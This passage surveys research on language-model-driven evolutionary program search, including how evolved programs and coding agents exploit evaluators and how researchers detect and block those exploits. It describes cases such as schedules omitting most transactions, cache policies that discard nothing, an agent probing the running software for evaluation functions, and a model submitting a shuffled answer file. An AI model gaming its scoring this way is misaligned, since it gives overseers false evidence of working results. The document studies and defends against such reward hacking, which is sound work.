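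The Zen-Score search took less than half a day on one graphics processor and found designs that reached up to 83.6% accuracy on ImageNet after training. This matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B5, a leading network of the time, and the new designs ran much faster. The Zen-Score itself does not penalise slow networks, and the speed came from a limit on how much computation a design could use.

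## Language models as mutation operators

Ageing evolution changes a network by drawing an operation from a list. AlphaEvolve and similar systems instead ask a language model to rewrite a program, usually with the objective stated in the prompt. Whether the mutation is independent of the objective depends on what else the prompt contains and on how the model learned to write code.

### From prompt to child program

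Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026), in *MadEvolve*, describe a system modelled on AlphaEvolve that evolves algorithms for cosmology. One step goes as follows:

1. The program draws a parent from the population, with some preference for high scorers.
2. It retrieves a few other programs as examples, including the best so far and some with a different structure.
3. It assembles a prompt from the parent's source code, the parent's results, areas for improvement and the examples.
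4. A language model returns either a patch, which changes particular lines, or a complete rewrite.
5. If the child contains new numerical settings, the program tunes them against the performance measure.
6. The evaluator scores the child, and the program adds it to the population.

A bit-flipping operator needs only the parent, but here the language model also receives the parent's results and examples of successful programs. Step 5 uses the objective without involving the model. In one version, the program tries perhaps ten values of a new setting, scores each and writes the best into the child, so the child has already been through a small round of selection before it joins the population.

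### Three routes for the objective

The objective can influence a language model's edits through the model's training data, the task description, and scores or comments in the prompt.

General-purpose models learn from large amounts of code that people intended to work, so their edits are biased towards working programs even when no one states a goal. Designers can also train a model for one objective. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) did this for programs that trade on financial markets. They took programs that had done well on past data, damaged them step by step and kept the changes that made them perform worse. They then reversed these changes, so that each example led from a worse program to a better one, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on descriptions of 13,551 of them.

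Searches with a model trained this way ended with better strategies than searches with the untrained model. On later market data, the average Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 0.16 with the trained model and −0.22 with the untrained one. But the training also taught the model the language of the trading programs, so the gain may not come from the direction of the edits. Training a second model on the same edits in both directions would separate the two effects.

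*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested how much the task description matters. It used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt includes the best known total and several hints, such as placing larger circles in the middle. All three runs with this prompt reached the total that ShinkaEvolve's designers had reported, compared with one of three runs with a prompt that explained only the task. Six runs are too few to show that the prompt made the difference, since four successes would split this way by chance one time in five even if the prompt had no effect.

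The hints didn't help every method. With them, the totals of two simpler searches fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints corrected mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make.

Designers can also choose how much the prompt reveals about the evaluation. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) evolved programs for least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear formula to data. The evaluator timed each program on a set of problems and checked its accuracy. The prompt contained the required accuracy and summary facts, such as the average size of the problems, but not the problems or their solutions. From the same starting program, the search found fast programs for a range of accuracy requirements. Either the prompt or selection could explain this, because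 changing the requirement changes both the prompt and the score used for selection.

Scores and comments enter the prompt during the search. A score shows how well a parent did, and a comment can also point out what to fix.

### Swapping the score

Suppose that a tester replaces the total of the circles' radii with the radius of the smallest circle. The tester keeps the parent, the example programs and the language model the same, but updates any text that conveys the score. The outcome depends on which routes are open:

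| What conveys the objective | Distribution of children after the swap |
|---|---|
| Task description, scores and comments | Can change through any of them |
| Task description only | Can change, because the description is different |
| Scores or comments only | Can change, more directly through comments |
| Nothing, with a general-purpose model | Does not change |
| Nothing in the prompt, but training on improvements in the old score | Does not change unless the tester also retrains the model |

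These answers follow from the definition of the test. None of the studies in this section ran it. A single unlabelled score reveals little about what the evaluator measures, but several programs with their scores may reveal a lot. Example programs reveal some of this even without scores, because they were selected using the old score. As with Vasylenko and Livnat's network, the result then depends on whether the tester keeps the same examples or replaces them with ones selected using the new score.

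The goal described in the prompt can also differ from what the evaluator scores. Suppose a prompt asks for summaries that readers find useful, while the evaluator counts facts. The language model may propose more useful summaries while selection favours longer ones with more facts. If the prompt instead explains that the evaluator counts facts, variation and selection both favour summaries with more facts, and the population can improve on this proxy faster than it would under blind mutation.

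### Neutral chains of language-model edits

When the prompt contains no goal and the search program accepts every valid child, only the language model's own tendencies guide the changes. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, ran neutral chains of this kind on small programs that steer an agent around a grid. The prompt contained the permitted commands, the parent program and a request for a changed version, but no score or task for the agent. Each chain was 300 accepted mutations long. If a child broke the rules of the programming language, the model had up to five more tries before a second model took over.

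Gurkan and colleagues counted the different programs and the different structures in each chain. A program's structure is its control flow and nesting, so changing the agent's "turn left" to "turn right" makes a new program but not a new structure.

The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. In 87% of these chains, the model visited fewer than 20 structures, so more than 93% of its mutations led to a structure that had already appeared. Classical mutation, which replaces a random branch of the program with a randomly generated one, visited about 143 structures per chain.

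The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues ran four of the instructions 30 times each from one starting program. The table gives averages per chain, with classical mutation from the main experiment for comparison:

| Instruction | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
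| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| Classical mutation | about 270 | about 143 |

The "exploratory" instruction produced as much variety as classical mutation, but the effect of an instruction's wording was hard to predict. From the smallest starting program, five instructions to make small or minor changes each led to only four programs, while "minor but meaningful modifications" led to 41.

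The choice of model mattered too. Gurkan and colleagues tried the four instructions on seven models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models. In its least varied chain, Claude Sonnet 4 visited six programs, all with the same structure. In its most varied chain, GPT-5 Mini with reasoning never returned to an earlier program and visited 225 structures. But each combination of model and instruction ran only once, and a single chain can be unrepresentative. In the main experiment, one chain with the "exploratory" instruction visited 162 programs, while the 30 later chains from the same starting point averaged 269.

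Part of the contrast with classical mutation may arise because many of the instructions were for small changes, whereas classical mutation can replace a large branch. But these chains also often returned to earlier programs, which small random changes would seldom do. One chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs.

In the chains, the language model produced some programs far more often than others. Random bit flips drift toward the most numerous kinds of strings, but numbers can't explain the language model's bias, because classical mutation found many other programs within reach.

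This variation is asymmetric but independent of any objective. The prompt contained no objective, so swapping one score for another would leave the chains unchanged. The variation's correlation with benefit is unknown because Gurkan and colleagues didn't run the programs. The favoured ones might be good, bad or average at any given task.

Such a bias could still limit a search, but it is uncertain how much it does in practice. A real search adds scores, other programs and selection, any of which might break the model's loops. The experiments also used a single miniature programming language and mostly small models. Real programming languages are much more common in training data, so models may vary programs written in them more freely.

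### Which language models search well

Once the prompt contains a goal, some language models search much better than others. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including finding short routes through 60 cities, discovering equations and writing rules for packing items into bins. Each search produced 30 generations of ten children, with parents chosen from the top 20% of the population.

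A model's ability to solve a task without evolution predicted only part of its final result. How often a search improved on its best score so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results. The novelty of a model's proposals did not predict success. Novel proposals helped only while the search stayed close to solutions that already scored well.

That comparison is partly circular, because a search reaches its final score through these improvements. The share of children that beat their parents is a less circular measure. Zhang and colleagues first predicted results from a model's ability without evolution and the average distance between parent and child, which together explained 20% of the variation in results. Adding the share of improved children raised this to 37%, and the distance then no longer mattered.

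They also mixed pairs of models that were equally good without evolution but differed in how often their children improved on the parents. The more children the weaker model supplied, the worse the search did at route finding and bin packing. The effect was less consistent at prompt improvement. Replacing one model with another changes more than the rate of improvement, so the experiment supports the explanation but does not isolate that rate as the cause.

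The 15 models date from 2023 to 2025 and include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their ranking is out of date, and the pattern may not hold for newer models.

A high rate of improvement doesn't show that a model responds to the score. A model that tends to untangle routes that cross, whatever the prompt contains, would often shorten them.

### Parents chosen without regard to score

If language models often improve on whatever parent they receive, choosing good parents may matter less. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on nine of the mathematical problems from the original AlphaEvolve work. In each, a program has to find an object, such as an arrangement of points, that proves as tight a bound as possible. Their method, sequential conditioned sampling, works like this:

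1. Ask a language model for 20 programs, using only the task description.
2. Run them and keep those that work.
3. Ask for 20 more. Add three working programs from the previous generation, chosen at random, and the bounds they achieved to each prompt.
4. Repeat step 3 until there have been ten generations, then start again from nothing.
5. When the money runs out, return the best program found at any point.

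With a budget of $20 per problem for each method, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling, which uses no parents, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost, so luck may have decided some comparisons. On a separate set of ten programming tasks, with each method limited to 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

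Sequential sampling still involves selection. The method discards programs that fail to run and returns the best of up to 1,200. The prompt also includes the parents' bounds, so the language model can build on only the best of the three programs. If it does, the variation operator is also selecting parents by score. Hiding the bounds would show how much the results depend on this selection.

Similar results can also mean that neither method did well. One problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. Sequential sampling found 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, while AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a much larger budget.

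As in architecture search, the choice of search space sometimes mattered more than the search. On one problem, AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to let programs use a larger family of functions. With this change, ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods all reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

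In *HypoEvolve*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also randomised the choice of parents, but found that this made the results worse. In their system, language models propose existing drugs that might treat a given cancer, and another language model compares the proposals in pairs. The program normally chooses a parent by drawing two proposals from a population of six and taking the one with the higher score. The table shows how much this rule improved results over random parents on two measures that the search did not use. The DepMap measure is how much more strongly this cancer's cells depend on the drug's target genes than other cancers' cells do. Open Targets rates the published evidence linking those genes to the cancer.

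| | DepMap | Open Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest proposal in the population | +0.088 | +0.218 |
| Population average | +0.075 | +0.128 |
| Best proposal in the population | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Proposal that the system returned | +0.090 | +0.156 |

This comparison removes only a small part of selection. Liu and colleagues changed only how parents are chosen, so the program would still have kept the top six of the 12 proposals in each generation. The top proposal is chosen in a third of the draws for parents under the normal rule, and in a sixth when parents are chosen at random.

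The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Choosing parents by score did not clearly improve the best candidate in either study. A mathematical bound is easy to check, so Gideoni and colleagues could identify the best program even if the others were poor. Liu and colleagues' system had to rely on a language model's judgement to choose a proposal, and often didn't return the one that did best on the external measures. The quality of the whole population matters more when the final choice is unreliable.

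### Withholding feedback

In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of written comments separately from that of scores. One language model wrote programs that draw charts, and another judged each chart with a score and written comments. The final charts averaged 59.85 out of 100 when the writer received both, and 54.30 when it received only the score. A single attempt by a baseline model averaged 46.20, so more than half of the gain over the baseline remained without comments. Zhao and colleagues give no margin of error for the drop. The judge also graded the final charts, so the comments may have helped partly by revealing this judge's preferences.

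Liu and colleagues withheld feedback from one of the systems they compared with their own and found no clear effect. Feedback changed the DepMap measure by −0.017 and the Open Targets measure by −0.010, while repeating the version without feedback changed them by +0.012 and +0.028.

The difference probably arose because the comments carried different kinds of information. A judge who can see a chart can point out a missing label, and the writer can add it. Feedback on a drug proposal comes from a language model that works only from text, so it can't measure whether a cancer's cells need a particular gene, which the DepMap data record. The outcome measures also differed, since Zhao and colleagues used the judge's own grades and Liu and colleagues used biological data.

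### Agents that experiment before they propose

Experiments can supply information that neither the language model nor its judge already has. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to produce variation and lets them write and run their own experiments. Three agents work in parallel, each developing its own line of programs, and they can read one another's work. An agent may run up to ten experiments on a program before submitting it to the evaluator. Peng and colleagues compared this system both with the same system minus the experiments and with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve.

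One task was to write a rule for placing items of different sizes into bins as they arrive. The table shows how many more bins the final rules used than a theoretical minimum, and the cost of the language model. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Language model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% ($1.08) | 5.54% ($0.42) | 5.74% ($3.06) |
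| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% ($4.48) | 6.30% ($0.56) | 5.54% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% ($3.69) | 5.98% ($0.34) | 6.13% ($1.10) |

The agents had no access to the evaluator's test cases, but the task description explained how to generate similar ones. In one run, an agent created 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of the waste came from gaps too small for any item. It designed a rule with 13 parameters to avoid such gaps, then adjusted the parameters one at a time, keeping changes that reduced waste on its own sequences. Its first submitted program lowered the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%, more than half of the improvement that an average run with this model achieved over 90 submissions.

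Experiments had a much larger effect than the comments in Liu and colleagues' test, because the agents were measuring something close to what the evaluator measures. The version without experiments had the same number of submissions but cost far less, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether it could catch up with the same budget. All three models were small and inexpensive, so the benefit for stronger models is unknown.

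### Selection inside the variation operator

The agent that adjusted 13 numbers used trial and error, with a selected score of its own. The same trial and error can count as either selection or variation, as in another of Peng and colleagues' tasks, which was to recover an equation for population growth from data. The hard part was finding the frequency of an oscillation, about 0.776.

Agents that ran experiments tried many frequencies on the data, kept the one with the smallest error and submitted a finished equation. Two of the three agents had the exact equation in their first submission. One agent without experiments submitted an equation for each frequency it tried and used the evaluator's score to choose the next frequency. It began this search at its 54th submission and found the right frequency at its 107th.

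In the second case, each rejected frequency belongs to a candidate that the evaluator scored, so selection is visible in a record of the search. In the first case, the rejected frequencies never enter the population. Under the Price equation, the improvement would count as transmission, the change between parent and child, as if the operator had proposed a good equation without testing alternatives. This resembles Gabora and Kauffman's extreme case, in which variation produces the improvement before selection acts on the population, except that here the variation step itself includes selection.

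Across 12 equation problems, agents that ran experiments made 316 submissions and recovered 11 equations, either exactly or with negligible extra terms. Agents that ran no experiments made 3,988 submissions and recovered six. In these problems, the agents had the evaluator's training data and could compute the score themselves, so their experiments could replace most of the evaluator's work. Each method ran only once per problem.

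The evidence for such a shift is weaker in systems that produce each child with a single request. Sequential sampling did well without choosing parents by score, but it still depended on the evaluator to remove broken programs and find the best one at the end. Measuring the shift with the Price equation would require the scores of all children, including rejected ones. The closest measure is Zhang and colleagues' share of improved children, but it doesn't weigh the improvements against the losses.

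Peng and colleagues leave open how much of evolutionary search an agent still needs. Their agents often read programs from other lines of descent, and 169 of the 215 submissions that followed such reading improved the best score in the agent's own line. Most of these submissions might have improved the score without the reading, which could be tested by a run where agents cannot read one another's programs.

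## Exploited scores in evolved programs and the checks against them

A comparison between evolutionary search and independent sampling can mislead if one method uses more computing power than the other, or if the highest-scoring program doesn't do the task. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) checked for both problems in 600 runs in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They ran each of three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent programs per task from a language model that saw only the task description.

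Researchers usually give evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of candidates. But evolutionary prompts include earlier programs, so each candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With equal numbers of candidates, evolution therefore uses about six times as many tokens. Oved and colleagues instead compared the methods using equal numbers of tokens.

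### Three transactions out of 300

The largest apparent advantage for evolution came on a task where a program orders 300 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling, but that program had placed only three of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator did not check for missing ones. Comparing the two methods at equal token use left the ratio at 5.06, because AdaEvolve had found this exploit early, after using few tokens.

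Oved and colleagues then re-ran the leading programs from both methods and gave credit only to those that placed every transaction. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX stayed at 1.04, because the best programs from all 40 of its runs had placed every transaction.

The winning program used the exploit in only three of the 120 runs on this task, but the exploit spread widely where it appeared. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates received its inflated score. A smaller study would probably have missed it. At this rate, the chance of encountering the exploit at least once is about 7% in three runs and about 64% in 40.

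Other evaluators also accepted programs that had not done the job:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast (sending data cheaply between cloud regions) | A plan that delivers no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that understates its own price | 2 of 113 |
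| PRISM (serving requests to language models) | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem (placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible) | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

After these corrections, evolution led independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and system. In a twelfth, OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, it was 1% behind, though the margin of error runs from 3% behind to 12% ahead. The other three are all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution led by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues suggest that editing a good program keeps helping for longer on that problem.

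These margins probably understate what evolution can do, since its scores were still rising when the pool of independent samples ran out. They also depend on the language model. The main runs used GPT-5 mini, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same corrections, evolution led by 6% to 59% on the three computing tasks. In the main runs, token accounting alone lowered evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%. Removing the exploit had a much larger effect on the task where it occurred.

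### A cache policy that discarded nothing

A language model reading a long text stores intermediate results for every token in a memory called the KV cache. An eviction policy saves memory by discarding the entries that seem least important. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved such policies with OpenEvolve. The evaluator measured how well a model handled long texts after the policy had supposedly discarded 83% of the cache.

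Two runs scored 95.6, the same as with a full cache, because their policies discarded nothing. The original code sorted the cache entries by importance and kept only the last $k$, where $k$ was the number allowed. In both runs, a mutation had deleted the short expression that selects the last $k$, so the policy kept the whole list, and the evaluator did not check the list's length. Poudel and colleagues restored the expression and retested the policies, which scored 68.2 and 27.0 with 88% of the cache discarded.

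The same deletion recurred in a later run of 1,500 rounds. By round 1,073, the search had found a policy that scored 90.7 without the deletion, close to the 91.2 of Poudel and colleagues' best policy. By round 1,264, a program with the deletion had reached 95.6, and the search did not keep the earlier policy. This time the deleted expression was in code marked as off limits, but the markers were only comments. OpenEvolve applied patches outside them, and its standard prompt did not mention them.

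The loss of the honest policy required both mutation and selection. Mutation outside the permitted area produced the exploit, and selection favored it because it scored five points more. Poudel and colleagues attribute the loss to the mutation, not to selection.

### What AlphaEvolve users reported

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. It describes exploits as a frequent problem. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Another found that a program had defined a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

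Participants often began with a short run, watched for loopholes, corrected the experiment and started again. The study draws on interviews, messages and usage records. It gives no count of exploits, so it supports the claim that experienced users often encounter them but does not establish a rate.

### Agent scaffolds chosen by luck

A winning program's score can be inflated even when the evaluator has no flaw to exploit. Gideoni and colleagues measured this effect, called the winner's curse, in the design of agent scaffolds, which are programs that organise several calls to a language model to answer one question. They compared two evolutionary systems, ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, with independent sampling. Each method scored its scaffolds on 30 competition mathematics questions from 2024, with three attempts at each question, and kept the best scaffold.

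On the 2025 questions, the accuracy of each of the three winning scaffolds fell by more than 10 percentage points. The accuracy of majority voting, in which the model answers a question five or ten times and the most common answer counts, fell by only about 5 points. Harder questions in 2025 could explain why accuracy fell for every method, but not why it fell more for the scaffolds that a search had picked.

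Gideoni and colleagues then re-evaluated the same scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions. All three scaffolds from the searches did worse than they had during selection. Independent sampling had seemed to beat ShinkaEvolve, but the difference disappeared, with ShinkaEvolve's scaffold having a 49% chance of beating the sampled one in a single evaluation. Majority voting did better than all three on the 2025 questions.

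The extra loss is about as large as chance would produce. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a point would take more than 60 attempts per question. With three attempts, the standard deviation is therefore about 2.2 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would appear about 5 points better than it was.

### Accident or knowledge of the evaluator

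Unlike a lucky score, an exploit must enter the population as a particular change to a program. Variation may produce that change by accident, as it did with Sims's falling creatures, or a language model may write it using information about the evaluator. Two rates would help separate the contributions of variation and selection: how often exploits appear among candidates whose parents, if any, contain no exploits, and how common exploits are in the population after selection.

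None of these studies reports both rates for the same task. Oved and colleagues do not say how many independent samples contained exploits, but their other figures allow a rough estimate for transaction scheduling. The 120 runs produced about 24,000 candidates. Because the exploit outscored legitimate programs, it would have finished first in almost any run in which it appeared, and it did so in three. Variation therefore produced it about once in 8,000 candidates, but selection raised its share to more than a third of the candidates in the worst run, as in the earlier arithmetic of rare exploits.

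Variation can also produce exploits often. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, had coding agents evolve programs that pack 26 circles into a square. A second model inspected the candidates and barred any exploit it found from becoming a parent. When the agents used GPT-5.2-Codex, the inspector flagged 7.8% of candidates, or 16.6% if the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. Flagged programs had no children, so unless the inspector missed many exploits, the agents must have produced most of the flagged ones afresh. The agents worked in a copy of the project that included the evaluation code, so they could see how the scoring worked.

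The inspector flagged none of the programs written by a smaller model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but they tested this on one task with two runs per condition. The smaller model also served as the inspector, so it may have missed exploits in its own programs. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes training models for machine-learning tasks, reports exploits particularly from smaller models on difficult tasks. In one example, a model shuffled the sample answer file and submitted it as a solution.

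The code of an exploit is sometimes a clue to its origin. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a Cloudcast program by Gemini 3.5 Flash that searched the running software for functions with names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner", then tried to use them to score different plans and pick the best. Random edits would hardly ever produce this code, so the model probably used what it had learned about how people build evaluators. The deletion in the cache policies, by contrast, could have been a careless edit.

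An exploit that plausibly arose by accident may still depend on the objective. The objective-swap test would settle whether it does, but none of these studies ran it. In this test, a tester gives the model the same exploit-free parents under two scores, only one of which rewards the exploit, and counts the exploits among all the children, including those that score badly.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that rewrites a program-writing agent and selects the new versions by a numerical grade. The researchers then tested the agents on 38 kernel-writing cases not used in selection. The original agent exploited the evaluator in 55% of cases, a descendant in 39% and a later descendant in 32%. An agent designed by people did so in 39%. Selecting on a score therefore doesn't always favour agents that exploit scores. But this is a single lineage, and the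 difference between the two descendants is only about three cases.

### Re-running the winners

Engineers can respond to inflated scores by changing what variation proposes or what selection keeps. Re-running the top candidates changes selection, and it works well against scores inflated by luck. Gideoni and colleagues propose re-evaluating only the top 20% of scaffolds more thoroughly, at about half the estimated cost of doing so for all of them. They combined this with a rule that favours scaffolds likely to beat all their rivals in a single evaluation. The scaffold they chose this way did about as well as majority voting with ten answers.

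Re-running does not catch a flaw that gives the same wrong score every time. When Oved and colleagues re-ran the Cloudcast plans that understated their price, the price was just as wrong. They detected the error only by comparing the network data in each plan with the real network.

A check after the search is also too late to stop an exploit from spreading through the population. In the three runs won by programs using the transaction exploit, all the top programs on record used it, so Oved and colleagues had to drop those runs. They recommend recording, during the search, how much of the task each candidate completes. Discarding the oldest candidates, as ageing evolution does in architecture search, would not help because children inherit the exploit.

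### Hidden tests

A hidden test scores programs on cases that the search did not use. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, evolved policies for running jobs on cheap cloud computers that the provider can withdraw at any time. The search used 30% of the recorded periods of availability, and the final evaluation used all of them. On the full set, the best evolved policy saved 6% more money on average than the best published policy.

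A policy that relied on peculiarities of the 30% would have done worse on the rest, so this is evidence that the improvement was general. A test on only the unseen 70% would have been stricter. Cheng and colleagues also did not compare this search with one that used all the records, so the benefit of holding some back is unknown.

New cases can't reveal a flaw in the scoring rule. If the rule rewards schedules for finishing early without checking that they include all 300 transactions, a schedule with only three will score well whatever the other 297 are. A hidden test used only to report the final result can expose an inflated score, but it doesn't affect variation or selection. If researchers repeatedly use the test to choose between candidates, it becomes part of the score used for selection and can suffer from the winner's curse too.

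### Rules for valid output

An evaluator can act on selection by withholding a score from any candidate whose output breaks a fixed rule. Poudel and colleagues changed their evaluator to require that a policy keep the permitted number of entries, without repeats. This rule would have stopped all three of their exploits.

The evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem already checked their outputs, and Oved and colleagues found no exploits among the winners of 240 runs. The comparison with scheduling programs was not controlled, since geometric arrangements are easier to check. Some evaluators for circle packing can still be exploited. When Ishibashi and colleagues ran the stronger model without an inspector, some scores exceeded ten billion, although the radii of 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 can't add up to more than 13.

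Ishibashi and colleagues removed these results by ignoring every score above 3. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* similarly discards Cloudcast scores above 0.015, because genuine programs reached only about 0.01. A cap like this is easy to apply, but it misses exploits that raise the score only slightly and would also reject a real breakthrough.

More detailed rules catch only the exploits their designers thought to specify. For example, the Cloudcast plans with false prices delivered all their data, so they did not break the rule against incomplete delivery.

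### Restricted edits

A program can also restrict variation by rejecting patches to protected code. Poudel and colleagues propose a change of about ten lines to OpenEvolve that would reject any patch outside the marked area, and a sentence in the prompt explaining the restriction. The code change would have blocked the exploit in the 1,500-round run. The prompt alone might reduce such edits, but the model may not follow it.

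Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, protect the score in a task where programs train a small language model as fast as possible. The language model that writes the programs may edit any part of the code, but the evaluator replaces the data settings and the loss function with its own before training starts. Edits to those parts can still occur but can't affect the score, so this protection acts on selection. It also rules out genuine improvements to the loss function, a limitation that Jin and colleagues accept. The search still reduced the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds. Jin and colleagues did not run the search without this protection, so the number of exploits it prevented is unknown.

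Protecting the evaluator's code does not stop exploits that work through a program's permitted output. AlphaEvolve can't modify its evaluation function, yet its users still often encountered exploits. The program that scheduled three transactions did not need to alter the evaluator either.

### A second model as inspector

An inspector that screens parents acts on selection and can catch exploits that no fixed rule covers. In Ishibashi and colleagues' runs with the stronger model, no impossible score passed inspection. But screening did not produce better packings. With scores above 3 removed, the best result without an inspector was 2.63599. With an inspector, it was 2.63599 or 2.63110, depending on whether the agents could use the database. Inspection also used tokens from the same budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

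Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure how often the inspector missed exploits or rejected legitimate programs. In the runs without the database, it flagged an average of 26 programs per run. If those were 95% of the exploits, it missed one or two per run, and the descendants of a single missed exploit with a high enough score could fill the population.

Before the search begins, AlphaEvolve's developers use a second model to check the experiment's set-up for known loopholes, so that the user can close them. Closing them changes what selection will reward. Bäuerle and colleagues report that the model was effective at finding common loopholes, but that new exploits still emerged often during the search.

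An inspector can also change variation if its verdicts are used to train the model that writes the programs. *Frontis-MA1* describes reinforcement learning in which a second model reads each program before it runs, and suspected exploits get a reward of −0.5 without being run. This training makes the first model less likely to write programs that the inspector recognises as exploits, but it may also favour exploits that the inspector overlooks.
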